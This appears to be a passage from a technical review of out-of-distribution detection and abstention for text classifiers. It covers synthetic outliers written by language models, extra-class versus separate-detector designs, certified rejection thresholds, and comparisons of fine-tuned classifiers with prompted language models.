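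Some indirect support comes from research on text-attributed graphs, which are networks of linked texts, such as scientific papers connected by citations. In *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model picked out probable outliers from unlabelled items, and a detector was trained on them. Its AUROC on the Pubmed dataset was 89.9%, compared with 66.3% for the best method that used no outliers. Some of the chosen items belonged to known classes, but accuracy on those classes didn't suffer. The paper's explanation is that the mistaken choices tend to lie near the boundary between known and unknown, where they make useful training examples. Outlier Exposure's collapse on TREC-10 shows that this can't be relied on.

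*LLM-Enhanced Energy Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026) is closer to CoNAL because it combines outliers written by language models with a contrastive loss, although the loss compares energies instead of MaxProb. Its method outperformed every baseline in its experiments and improved the AUROC on the Citeseer dataset by 3.6%. These graph studies make it more plausible that outliers from a language model are useful in general, but their detectors can also use the links between texts, which an ordinary text classifier doesn't have.

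## Does the idea work with larger classifiers and safety tasks?

Xu and colleagues ran most of their CoNAL experiments on BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. Abbas and colleagues at IBM tried the same basic idea on Llama-2 classifiers with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their tasks included detecting toxic comments, classifying sentiment and filtering inputs for a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. Training on machine-written outliers made these classifiers much better at rejecting text from other domains. But the generator's prompts described the test outliers. Even so, the classifiers still accepted more than half of the outliers on two near-OOD tests.

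### An extra class or a separate detector

Abbas and colleagues use the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to generate the outliers, in one stage for near-OOD text and two for far-OOD text. They then either add a class to the classifier, so that a toxicity classifier labels each input "toxic", "non-toxic" or "neither", or leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate model to detect unfamiliar inputs.

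The extra class requires only one model, but training on outliers changes that model and could make it less accurate on familiar text. A separate detector can't change the classifier's labels. Engineers can add a detector to a classifier already in use, and retrain the detector when new kinds of outlier appear. However, this means running a second model on every input, which takes considerable compute if both models have billions of parameters.

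With unlimited data, the two designs would produce the same confidence scores. The formula for Outlier Exposure (OE) used $r(x) = P_{\text{in}}(x)/(P_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda P_{\text{out}}(x))$, which is the probability that a text from the combined training data is a familiar one. For a classifier with an extra class, the output that minimises cross-entropy is

$$p_y(x) = r(x)\,P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{neither}}(x) = 1 - r(x).$$

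A separate detector trained on the same texts learns $r(x)$, and an ordinary classifier learns $P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)$. Multiplying their outputs gives the same $p_y(x)$ as a single classifier that learns to abstain. The choice between the pair and the single classifier therefore depends on how much compute each needs to run and how well each learns from limited data.

### What the extra class adds

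OE has only the known classes to work with, so it expresses "this is foreign" in the same way as "this could be either". Suppose the outliers include mathematics problems and the familiar data don't. These are the best possible outputs for a borderline comment and a mathematics problem:

| Text | OE | Extra class |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline comment | 50% toxic, 50% non-toxic | 50% toxic, 50% non-toxic, 0% neither |
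| Mathematics problem | 50% toxic, 50% non-toxic | 0% toxic, 0% non-toxic, 100% neither |

If the system only has to abstain, treating both texts alike may be fine. But a human moderator should probably see the comment and has no reason to see the mathematics problem. The extra class lets the system handle them differently.

However, the extra class is more vulnerable to mislabelled outliers. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the outliers belongs to the known classes and has the same distribution as the training data. In theory, OE still ranks the right class highest. With an extra class, the formula implies that a known class outscores "neither" only if its true probability is above $\lambda\rho$. If $\lambda = 1$ and half the outliers are mislabelled, as in the sample of CoNAL's news stories, that threshold is 50%. A story with a 45% chance of being World, 40% of being Sci/Tech and 15% of being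 Sports would be classified as "neither".

If a developer pools the real and generated examples, $\lambda$ is the number of generated outliers per real example, and the limit can exceed 1. Pooling 100,000 generated questions with the 2,800 real ones in TREC-10 would make $\lambda$ about 36. Even if only a tenth of the generated questions were mislabelled, the limit would be 3.6. No probability can be that high, so the best classifier would answer "neither" to every question. Drawing equal numbers of real and generated examples in each training batch avoids this extreme.

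Mislabelling should be much rarer for far-OOD text, since a generated mathematics problem is unlikely to resemble an online comment. Abbas and colleagues report that their classifiers remained highly accurate on familiar text.

### Evidence from images

In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared OE with an extra class on five image datasets. Both methods used the same 300,000 random images as outliers. The table gives the average FPR95, the share of foreign inputs accepted, for networks trained from scratch. "Extreme noise" means random images with pixel values far outside the normal range.

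| Training | Extreme noise | Six ordinary test sets |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 99.9% | 46.7% |
| OE | 94.1% | 22.2% |
| Plain extra class | 51.3% | 8.2% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 8.4% |

On the ordinary test sets, the plain extra class accepted far fewer foreign images than OE did. Rashid and colleagues attribute this to the extra class having an output trained to detect outliers, while OE relies on the highest probability among the known classes. On the dataset with 100 classes, where doubt about the right label is presumably common, the extra class had an FPR95 of 27.5% and OE had 60.2%.

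PreLoad, their own method, is designed to stop a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 100% as inputs move far from the training data. A plain extra class is not guaranteed to prevent this, because its logit grows linearly like the others and one of them may outgrow it. PreLoad calculates the extra logit from the *squares* of the network's features, with positive weights. Suppose a known class has the logit $2g$ for a feature $g$, and the extra class has $0.1g^2 - 5$. At $g = 5$ the known class leads by 10 to −2.5, but at $g = 50$ the extra class leads by 245 to 100. Rashid and colleagues prove that this design keeps confidence in a known class from approaching 100% as the input grows without limit.

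The proof doesn't cover the plain extra class that Abbas and colleagues use, but that matters little for their classifiers because Llama-2, like BERT, normalises its internal vectors. For text, the better argument for an extra class is that it separates uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input is familiar.

### Results from easy to hard

Abbas and colleagues tested nine pairs of familiar and foreign datasets. In several, the familiar data came from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The classifier trained on synthetic outliers accepted none of the school mathematics problems at the usual 95% threshold. It accepted 10.16% of short film reviews, while the best method that only recalculates confidence accepted 61.89%.

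BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled by type of harm, was much harder. The FPR95 was 55.78% and 66.38% on two near-OOD splits. Random guessing would give 95%, so the classifiers did better than chance, but a filter that accepts more than half of unfamiliar inputs is of limited use. OodGAN's results followed the same pattern.

The filter for the reward model was 94.8% accurate when trained on generated outliers and 95.2% accurate when trained on real ones, so generated text worked almost as well in this case. In CoNAL's experiments, however, real examples worked much better than generated ones.

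Another test measured selective classification, with Civil Comments as the familiar data and ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, as the outliers. When the classifier answered on 80% of the inputs, it abstained on 60% of the outliers. DICE, which calculates confidence after dropping the less important weights in the output layer, abstained on 34%, and abstaining at random would remove 20%.

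That 60% may be the highest score possible. The paper doesn't give the proportion of outliers in the test set, but the results fit one in three. In that case, abstaining on 20% of the inputs could remove at most 0.20 / 0.333 = 60% of the outliers, and the classifier that scored 60% would have abstained only on outliers. The 20% that DICE abstained on would have included familiar comments amounting to about 9% of all inputs.

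ToxiGen is a lenient test in one respect, because a language model wrote its statements, while people wrote the comments in Civil Comments. A classifier trained on outliers from Llama 3 could do well by recognising machine-written prose, without learning anything about the subject matter.

CoNAL's gains were clearest for small classifiers, but these results show that a larger classifier doesn't remove the need for outliers. A Llama-2 classifier many times larger than BERT still accepted most film reviews when trained only on familiar data.

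### Is a film review neither toxic nor non-toxic?

It is less clear whether accepting them was a mistake. Film reviews without insults and mathematics problems are both non-toxic, so a confident label may be right, as with the Yelp reviews. MaxProb may have done worse than chance on mathematics problems partly because they obviously contain no abuse.

An operator may still want to reject such inputs, either to learn that a comment filter is receiving homework or because they don't trust labels on text that nobody has checked. But FPR95 counts every accepted film review as a failure, even if its label is correct. It would help to know how often the classifier mislabelled the foreign texts, since abstaining is most valuable when the classifier would otherwise be wrong.

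The results were weakest on held-out types of harm in BeaverTails, which are closer to the novel classes that CoNAL was designed for.

### Prompts that describe the test

The prompts that Abbas and colleagues gave Llama 3, listed in their paper's appendix, name the topic or format of each test set. For example, the classifier trained on similar synthetic text before it was tested on real mathematics problems. A developer who knew the likely outliers in advance could do the same. A coding assistant's filter will receive recipes and poems, and writing prompts for those takes little effort. But the results don't measure how well the method handles outliers that nobody anticipated.

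CoNAL's experiments were stricter, because Xu and colleagues removed the missing class's name from the generated labels. Supplying the name helped only slightly, but that result applies to classes within one domain, where stories about other missing genres already resemble the test stories. A hint could help much more with far-OOD text, where different kinds of outliers lack this resemblance. Knowing that the outliers will be mathematics problems, for example, rules out almost every other kind of text.

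(The appendix shows no prompt for the reward-model task, so it is unclear how closely the synthetic text there followed the test data.)

One way to test whether the method handles unexpected inputs is to train on outliers written for one test set and measure detection on another. Abbas and colleagues include a cross-dataset experiment, but their main scores come from matched prompts and so should not be used to estimate performance on unexpected inputs. Image research suggests that transfer depends on how varied the training outliers are. Rashid and colleagues trained an extra class on a broad mix of images, and it worked well on test sets chosen separately. Li and colleagues used cups and skyscrapers, which were too narrow a set to do the same. A developer who can't predict the outliers should therefore generate many kinds of text.

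The baselines are another weakness. Abbas and colleagues compared their method with confidence scores from classifiers that had never trained on an outlier, and left out CoNAL and OE with ordinary text. Their comparison shows that training on outliers helps, which has been known since 2018, but not that a language model has to write the outliers. Two methods that need less compute, OE with Wikipedia sentences and distances in RoBERTa's original features, have also come close to perfect on far-OOD text. Both belonged in the comparison, though the experiments that showed this used other datasets and models, so they don't prove that either method would match the zero on mathematics problems.

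### Leaving the choice of outliers to the model

A developer without a description of the outliers can ask a model to propose them, as Novelty Prompting does. The proposals depend heavily on what else is in the prompt. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MM-OOD, an image method that asks a model that accepts both pictures and text to name classes a detector might encounter. When the prompt contained familiar pictures, the suggested classes stayed close to those pictures. This helped with near-OOD images, lowering FPR95 in one test to 3.8%, from 7.0% with a text-only method, but it made far-OOD detection worse. For far-OOD images, MM-OOD therefore starts with a text prompt, has an image generator draw the suggested class, and shows that picture to the model instead. This cut FPR95 from 2.2% to 1.1% when the familiar data were food photographs, but made almost no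 difference with birds. The real stories in CoNAL's prompts may also have kept the model's output close to the familiar data.

Another option is to take outliers from the system's own inputs. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models*, had a language model flag unlabelled test items that seemed to fit no known class. They removed some of the errors by comparing linked items, then used the remaining flagged items to train a classifier with one extra class for outliers. This method doesn't require guessing what outliers will look like, but it can't start until some have arrived.

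### Learning only what is typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that methods using synthetic outliers, like that of Abbas and colleagues, need an "OOD oracle" to anticipate threats and so fail against unknown ones. Their safety filter, T3, is in effect a separate detector that trains only on acceptable prompts, without outliers, and flags anything unusual.

T3 converts each text into a vector with three embedding models and takes four measurements for each model. For two of these, it draws a ball around each safe example, just large enough to reach that example's $k$ nearest safe neighbours, and checks whether any of the balls contain the new text and how many do. For the other two, it draws a ball around the new text, just large enough to reach its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other incoming texts, and looks at how many safe examples lie inside.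 T3 then passes the twelve numbers to a simple statistical model of how such numbers are distributed for safe text. Because half the measurements involve other incoming texts, a text's score can depend partly on which texts arrive with it.

Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on a collection of about 40,000 safe prompts and tested it against harmful text from many sources. These are some of the AUROCs for one version of T3 and for DuoGuard, a filter trained on harmful examples:

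| Harmful text | T3 | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4% | 82.7% |
| Civil Comments | 96.8% | 87.9% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8% | 82.4% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 85.3% |

T3 did extremely well on the first three and poorly on BeaverTails, where the synthetic outliers had also done poorly. The test design probably explains much of this. All the safe examples came from the collections of instructions and conversations that T3 was trained on, while the harmful ones came from separate datasets. A filter could separate tweets from instructions without detecting that the tweets were offensive, and it might flag a harmless tweet too. Similarly, T3 kept an AUROC of about 98% in 14 languages after training on English, but a fair test would also need harmless prompts in the other 13.

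The paper also overstates T3's lead over the baselines. When set to catch 95% of the offensive tweets, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, which the paper compares with 75.2% for "the best baseline", DuoGuard. (This is FPR95 defined as the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged.) But in the same results, Google's Perspective API flagged only 51.7%. On another set of hateful and offensive posts, the paper compares T3's 3.5% with 61.7%, although Perspective's rate was 10.7%. On Civil Comments, Perspective did slightly better than T3, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

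T3 had an AUROC of 98% against a technique that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. It did no better than chance on a dataset that pairs an answer people preferred with one they rejected for the same prompt, and every other method that Ganguly and colleagues tried also scored about 50%. They attribute this to the data, since even the preferred answers contained a lot of toxic language, and they conclude that T3 depends on a carefully chosen set of safe examples.

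Unusualness is also an imperfect sign of harm, since a request in an obscure technical field may be perfectly safe and an insult may use ordinary words. Ganguly and colleagues accept that borderline cases need a system that can reason about context, and suggest using T3 as a fast first screen. In their tests it added at most 6% to generation time, even when it checked the output every 20 tokens. For a classifier with known classes, a screen like this could catch strange inputs that no prompt writer thought of. It would probably still miss the business story among other news stories, because that story's style and domain are typical.

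## How should the threshold be set, and what does it guarantee?

AUROC and AUAC measure a classifier's performance across all possible thresholds, but a working system needs a single threshold, which its developer has to choose before any novel inputs arrive. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) notes that research on detecting foreign inputs often ignores this choice. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper gives a procedure that guarantees a chosen error rate, but only if future inputs resemble the data used to set the threshold. Even a modest share of novel inputs can raise the error rate to several times the guaranteed level.

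### A guaranteed error rate

The developer sets aside labelled examples that the classifier hasn't trained on. They also choose a target error rate among answered inputs and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. Geifman and El-Yaniv then search for the lowest threshold that meets the target:

1. Sort the held-out examples by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the $n$ examples that this threshold accepts and the $k$ errors among them.
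3. Find the error rate $b$ at which so few errors would be very unlikely, by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{s}$$

4. If $b$ is below the target, try a lower threshold, which answers more inputs. Otherwise, try a higher one.

The left side of the equation is the probability of $k$ or fewer errors among $n$ answers if the true error rate is $b$. The search tries $s$ thresholds, and dividing $\delta$ by $s$ allows for the extra chances of a lucky result. Each try halves the remaining range, so a search over 1,000 examples takes only ten tries.

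Suppose the news classifier has 1,000 held-out stories, a target of 2% and a $\delta$ of 5%. A threshold that accepts 900 stories meets the target with up to seven errors, or 0.8% of those accepted. With eight errors, the bound is just over 2%. A threshold that accepts fewer than 263 stories can't be shown to meet the target, even if it makes no errors.

Some developers skip the bound and pick a threshold where the held-out error rate is just below the target. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) warns that they often call the result "risk-controlled". In the example, they would accept a threshold that gives 17 errors in 900, although the true error rate could easily be above 2%.

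Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They used about 5,000 held-out images, a target of 1% and a $\delta$ of 0.1%. The network answered on 78.6% of fresh images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The bound is valid for any confidence score, but it can be far from the target if the score ranks inputs badly.

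### What novel inputs do to the guarantee

The proof assumes that held-out examples and future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Held-out stories from World, Sports and Sci/Tech don't meet this assumption if future inputs also include business news.

Suppose a threshold gives 2% error at 90% coverage on known classes, but 10% of inputs are novel and the classifier answers half of those. Of 1,000 inputs, 900 belong to known classes. The classifier answers 810 of these and gets 16.2 wrong on average. It also answers 50 of the 100 novel inputs and gets all 50 wrong. That makes 66.2 errors in 860 answers, an error rate of 7.7%.

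If the classifier accepted only a quarter of the novel inputs, there would be 41.2 errors in 835 answers, or 4.9%. Better detection would therefore remove about half of the excess error, but the rate would still be more than twice the target. In general, if $\pi$ is the novel share, $a$ the share of novel inputs accepted, and $c$ and $e$ the coverage and error rate on known classes, the overall error rate is

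$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,c\,e + \pi a}{(1-\pi)\,c + \pi a}.$$

| Novel share of traffic | Error, half accepted | Error, a quarter accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 20.8% | 12.4% |

Adding more held-out stories from known classes would tighten the bound without changing any of these figures. The guarantee still limits errors on known-class inputs, as long as those inputs haven't changed. A developer who is sure that novel inputs make up at most 10% of the traffic can also calculate that the error rate would be 12.8% in the worst case, where the classifier accepts all of them.

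Some guarantees still hold when the data change in particular ways. The method in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) controls errors separately for each class, so its guarantee holds even if the class proportions change. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), reweighting the held-out data can restore a guarantee when the inputs themselves change. Neither approach covers a novel class, because the held-out data contain no examples of it to count or reweight.

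In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often certified thresholds fail when inputs change. They used small language models that choose from a list of options, and set thresholds for a 10% error rate with a method similar to Geifman and El-Yaniv's. They tested each of nine input changes three times. With the smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, the error rate under a MaxProb threshold exceeded the target in 15 of 27 tests and averaged 16.0%. With a score that also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options, it exceeded the target in five. With Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the target in five tests with MaxProb and three with the other score.

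Only one of the nine changes added requests outside the listed classes. The others included new subjects, different class proportions and reworded options, so certified thresholds can fail even when no new classes appear.

Switching to a stricter threshold after detecting a change usually helped. But on CLINC150 requests, half of them out of scope, the switch cut Qwen3-0.6B's coverage from 14% to 5%, while the error rate among its answers rose from 7.2% to 8.6%.

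### Finding novel examples to test on

Without any novel examples, a developer can still control how many familiar inputs the system rejects. *Rainproof* (2022) sets its threshold so that at least 80% of familiar text passes, but this does not control how much novel text passes. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* chose its threshold using misclassified familiar images in place of novel ones. Detection was usually worse than with a threshold chosen on real novel images, but still acceptable. For text, this method could miss confident mistakes such as the one on the hotel story, because misclassified familiar stories are often borderline cases with low confidence.

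Real examples are better but scarce. Larson and colleagues collected 1,200 out-of-scope requests for CLINC150 and reserved 100 for validation. If a classifier accepts 25 of 100 such requests, its true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 35%. If 10% of traffic is novel, that range implies an overall error rate between 4% and 6% in the earlier example. In image experiments, *LLC* (2021) found that the performance of a threshold tuned on foreign images also depended on the ratio of familiar to foreign images in the validation set.

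Generated examples could stand in for the missing labeled validation data. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, using image detectors that look for defective products or unfamiliar species. They made artificial anomalies by blending pairs of normal images or by pasting part of an image elsewhere in it. Using these to choose among ten pre-trained networks, they picked the one that was actually best in seven of eight cases. Unrelated images were no use for choosing a network because the detectors caught them too easily.

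This is encouraging for choosing between classifiers, which requires only their relative performance. To set a threshold, a developer needs to know what share of real novel inputs will pass, and generated examples can misrepresent that share in several ways:

- **They may be too easy.** If the classifier accepts 10% of generated examples but 50% of real novel inputs, the developer will expect an error rate of 3.2% and get 7.7%.
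- **They may be too hard.** If the classifier accepts 80% of them, the developer will expect 10.8% and may raise the threshold, losing correct answers unnecessarily.
- **They may belong to known classes.** Suppose half of them do, as with GPT-J's news stories, and the classifier accepts 90% of those but only 25% of the novel ones. It will seem to accept 57.5% of novel inputs.

How difficult the generated examples are depends on the prompt. In *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, Li, Larson and Leach (2024) generated difficult unsupported requests, which classifiers wrongly accepted more often than ordinary ones. Mislabelled examples are easier to deal with, because someone can check a few hundred texts by hand.

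The bias is worst when the developer validates on examples the classifier trained on, because a low acceptance rate on those mainly shows that training worked. New stories from the same generator are a better test, but they may resemble the training stories in style and subject. Reserving entire genres for validation and having a different model write those stories would be safer.

The developer can also hide each known class in turn, as in the CoNAL experiments, and count how many of its texts the retrained classifier accepts. This uses only human-written text, but it takes one training run per class, and hidden classes may be easier to detect than real new ones.

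### Assumed costs and an assumed novel share

Validation examples can't show how much each kind of mistake matters or how common novel inputs will be, so whoever sets the threshold has to assume both. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) makes these assumptions explicit and distinguishes three errors: accepting an unknown input, mislabeling a known input, and rejecting a known input.

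Their model represents each text as a point on a sphere. Texts from a known class cluster around a central point, while unknown texts can fall anywhere with equal probability. Let $\beta$ be the assumed share of unknown inputs, $u$ the density of unknown texts at a given point and $v$ the average density of the known classes there. The probability that a text at that point is unknown is

$$P_0 = \frac{\beta u}{\beta u + (1-\beta)v}.$$

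Suppose $v$ is four times $u$ for the hotel story, and one known class is seven times as likely as all the others combined. Accepting an unknown input costs 5 and either of the other errors costs 1. The expected costs are:

| Assumed novel share | Chance story is unknown | Cost of answering | Cost of abstaining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 0.26 | 0.97 | answer |
| 50% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.80 | abstain |

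The text and the classifier are the same in both rows, and only the assumption about the traffic differs. The decision depends just as much on the costs. If all three errors cost 1, the expected cost of answering in the second row would be 0.30, so the system should answer.

Erlygin and colleagues instead use these risks to choose which decisions a person should check. They leave the acceptance threshold fixed and rank decisions by a weighted sum of the risks, plus a penalty for poorly supported rejections. They set $\beta$ to 50% throughout and report that their model is robust to this choice. The hotel example shows that accept-or-reject decisions are not robust to it, though the ranking may be.

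Erlygin and colleagues scored each ranking from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect) at a threshold that accepts 10% of unknown inputs. Tuning the weights on validation data raised the score from 0.14 to 0.71 on CLINC150 and from 0.02 to 0.54 on AGNews. MaxProb scored 0.68 on CLINC150 and 0.06 on AGNews, so the tuned ranking was only slightly better than MaxProb on CLINC150.

Tuning for average performance can also hide poor detection of the errors that matter most. On Yahoo Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic, nearly all the errors were false rejections. The tuned score detected those well, with an AUROC of 90%, but its AUROC was only 20% for false acceptances, the unknown questions that the system had accepted. A developer who is most concerned about false acceptances should set the weights according to the harm each type of error would do, instead of tuning them.

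Results from an earlier paper cast doubt on the improvement over previous methods. In *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026) trained a small network to predict errors from measures of ambiguity between classes and of the quality of the text's representation. They reported a score of 0.85 for this method on DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia articles. The later paper describes the setup as unchanged but reports 0.52 for the same method on that dataset, and 0.72 for the new method.

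### Familiar requests in unfamiliar words

A threshold can also make a classifier abstain too often on known classes. The error guarantee doesn't prevent this, since a system that never answers gives no wrong answers. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches*, built two datasets to test for this problem. They found intents that appear under different names in several public collections, trained classifiers on requests from one collection, and tested them on requests from the others. For example, a classifier might learn the alarm intent from "tomorrow i would like an alarm for 9 tomorrow" and then receive "wake me up after 2 hours".

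The first dataset, CLINC14-COV, has 14 intents, and the second, HWU12-COV, has 12. Both also include 1,000 out-of-scope requests in each test. The table gives F1 scores on the known intents:

| Method | CLINC14, familiar phrasing | CLINC14, new phrasing | HWU12, familiar phrasing | HWU12, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 88.2 | 71.7 | 87.5 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.1 | 71.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 |
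| ODIST | 90.1 | 71.0 | 90.1 | 83.1 |
| DCLOOS | 92.2 | 57.6 | 93.7 | 80.1 |

Every method got worse with new phrasing. DCLOOS, which trains on synthetic outliers, had the best scores on familiar phrasing and the worst on new phrasing in both datasets. ODIST also trains on synthetic outliers, but its scores fell about as much as those of the Mahalanobis distance, so the type of outlier probably matters. CoNAL could have the same problem as DCLOOS if its generated examples resemble unusual phrasings of known classes.

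The threshold caused many of the errors. In one run with the Mahalanobis distance, when the classifier had to answer every time, it mislabelled only two of 30 rephrased requests for the date. When it could reject requests, it made 24 errors, mostly because requests it had labelled correctly scored on the wrong side of the threshold. Khosla and Gangadharaiah had chosen that threshold using real out-of-scope requests, so good novel examples aren't enough if the known examples all come from one source.

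Classifiers trained on only five or ten examples per intent lost less accuracy when the phrasing changed, possibly because they had not overfitted to one style. Inputs from familiar classes can also be misclassified instead of rejected. In tests on images, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that classifiers became confidently wrong more often as familiar classes changed in appearance.

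### Certifying the threshold on live inputs

The most direct remedy is to repeat the procedure on real traffic. The developer labels a random sample of incoming texts, counts every answer on a novel text as an error and searches for a new threshold. The sample contains novel classes and new phrasings in their actual proportions, so the guarantee holds until the traffic changes again. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends detecting such changes with statistical tests that compare new inputs with old ones.

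Saeed and colleagues trained their models further on labelled examples from three new tasks, including CLINC150. With the old threshold, the models answered none of the CLINC150 requests. After they certified a new threshold on 160 labelled requests, Qwen3-0.6B answered 44.5% with an error rate of 4.5%, and Qwen3-4B answered 67.0% with an error rate of 3.5%. On some tasks, though, 160 examples were too few for reliable results. Qwen3-0.6B answered 1.2% of the financial news inputs and got 40% of those wrong, and its error rate on its original tasks was 11.6%, above the 10% target.

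## Would it be simpler to let a large language model classify and abstain?

A language model that can name missing news genres could also classify the stories itself. The developer would write a prompt with the labels World, Sports, Sci/Tech and "none of these", and would not need to generate outliers or train a classifier. This is probably the better option for a service with little traffic and no labelled examples. With plenty of labelled data, fine-tuned classifiers are usually at least as accurate on known classes and cost far less to run. Language models often reject more inputs from unseen classes, but partly because they abstain more often overall.

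### The same 5,500 requests

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, on CLINC150. Claude received only the list of intents and the option of answering "out of scope". RoBERTa learned rejection as an extra class from real out-of-scope requests. Their percentages work out to roughly these counts:

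| Outcome | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported request, right intent | 4,320 | 4,014 |
| Supported request, wrong intent | 169 | 328 |
| Supported request, rejected | 11 | 158 |
| Out-of-scope request, rejected | 581 | 856 |
| Out-of-scope request, answered | 419 | 144 |

Overall, RoBERTa was right on 89.1% of requests and Claude on 88.5%, a statistical tie. The tie depends on the mix of requests, 18% of which were out of scope. If every mistake is equally bad, RoBERTa does better whenever that share is below about 20%.

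The comparison also unfairly favors Claude, because the two systems abstained at different rates. RoBERTa answered 89% of the requests and got 12.0% of those wrong, while Claude answered 82% and got 10.5% wrong. RoBERTa would have matched Claude on both figures by withholding its 422 least confident answers if 116 of them (just over a quarter) were wrong. That seems likely, since 12% of all its answers were wrong and errors tend to have low confidence, but Rodrigues and Vas didn't test it.

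On ATIS, a set of questions about flights, RoBERTa scored 95.9% and Claude scored 84.1%, partly because Claude often got compound labels such as "flight+airfare" nearly but not exactly right.

Claude's advantage was clearest when the labels changed. A RoBERTa trained on 75 of the CLINC150 intents could only score 0% on the other 75, because its output layer had no place for the new labels. Claude scored 93.9% after receiving the new list. A developer would retrain RoBERTa, but that takes labelled examples. With only five labelled examples per intent, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 64.2% on the full CLINC150 test.

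### Labels that need examples

In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared RoBERTa with large language models on AGNews, with all four classes known. RoBERTa's F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 94.6%, compared with 91.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 87.9% for GPT-4o. Adding examples to the prompt helped GPT-4o a little and made Claude slightly worse. On film reviews, the language models beat RoBERTa's 94.8%, and the best of them reached 96.5%.

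*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports a similar split. Language models matched or beat a fine-tuned classifier on sentiment, but most did worse on topic and genre. The paper attributes the difference to topic and genre labels following specific guidelines, which a classifier can learn from examples.

"None of these" can be that kind of label too. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a study of reports about violent attacks, prompted models scored F1 of 0.03 to 0.09 on the category "Unknown", compared with 0.61 and 0.65 for fine-tuned classifiers. The prompted models had no way to learn when the human coders used that label. Rejecting a business story should be easier, because it depends less on the coders' habits.

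Do current models notice when the right option is missing? Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with the option "I abstain from answering". They then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. Abstention rose by only 5.05 points on average:

| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed |
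|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

These questions are much harder than sorting news, and no expert checked them. A model that can't answer a question also can't detect that the right answer is missing, whereas most models can classify a hotel appointment as business news. The differences between models still give developers reason for caution, because switching models could affect how often a system abstains far more than the inputs do.

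### Cost, delay and control

Rodrigues and Vas put the price of Claude Haiku at $0.25 per 1,000 requests, which comes to about $91 a year at a thousand requests a day and about $91,000 a year at a million a day. Valdes Gonzalez estimated that classifying a million AGNews stories would cost $6 to $10 with fine-tuned classifiers on rented servers and $276 to $1,272 with large language models, at January 2026 prices.

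The difference in delay depends more on the set-up. Rodrigues and Vas measured a median of 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa on a local machine and 981 milliseconds for Claude over the internet. When Valdes Gonzalez put the classifiers on a cloud server too, they took 108 to 197 milliseconds per news story, and the language models took 332 to 1,435. On long film reviews, RoBERTa was slower than GPT-4o (622 milliseconds against 345) because RoBERTa ran on two virtual processor cores.

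A developer who uses a hosted language model also has to send every input to another company. Running an open model on the developer's own hardware avoids this, but requires more powerful machines than BERT does. CoNAL raises fewer privacy concerns because GPT-3 received only class names, and GPT-J, which received real stories, can run locally.

The abstention rate is harder to control with a prompt. A developer can freely adjust a fine-tuned classifier's threshold, but Valdes Gonzalez notes that hosted models typically return only a label, or likelihoods that aren't comparable between providers or versions. If the provider updates the model, a threshold certified on the old version may no longer hold.

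With an open model, the developer can calculate the probability of each label and set a threshold for abstaining. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of at most 80.2% for the confidence of such models. Asking the models to state their confidence gave better-calibrated values but significantly worse AUROCs, so stated confidence is the worse choice for abstention, where only the ranking matters.

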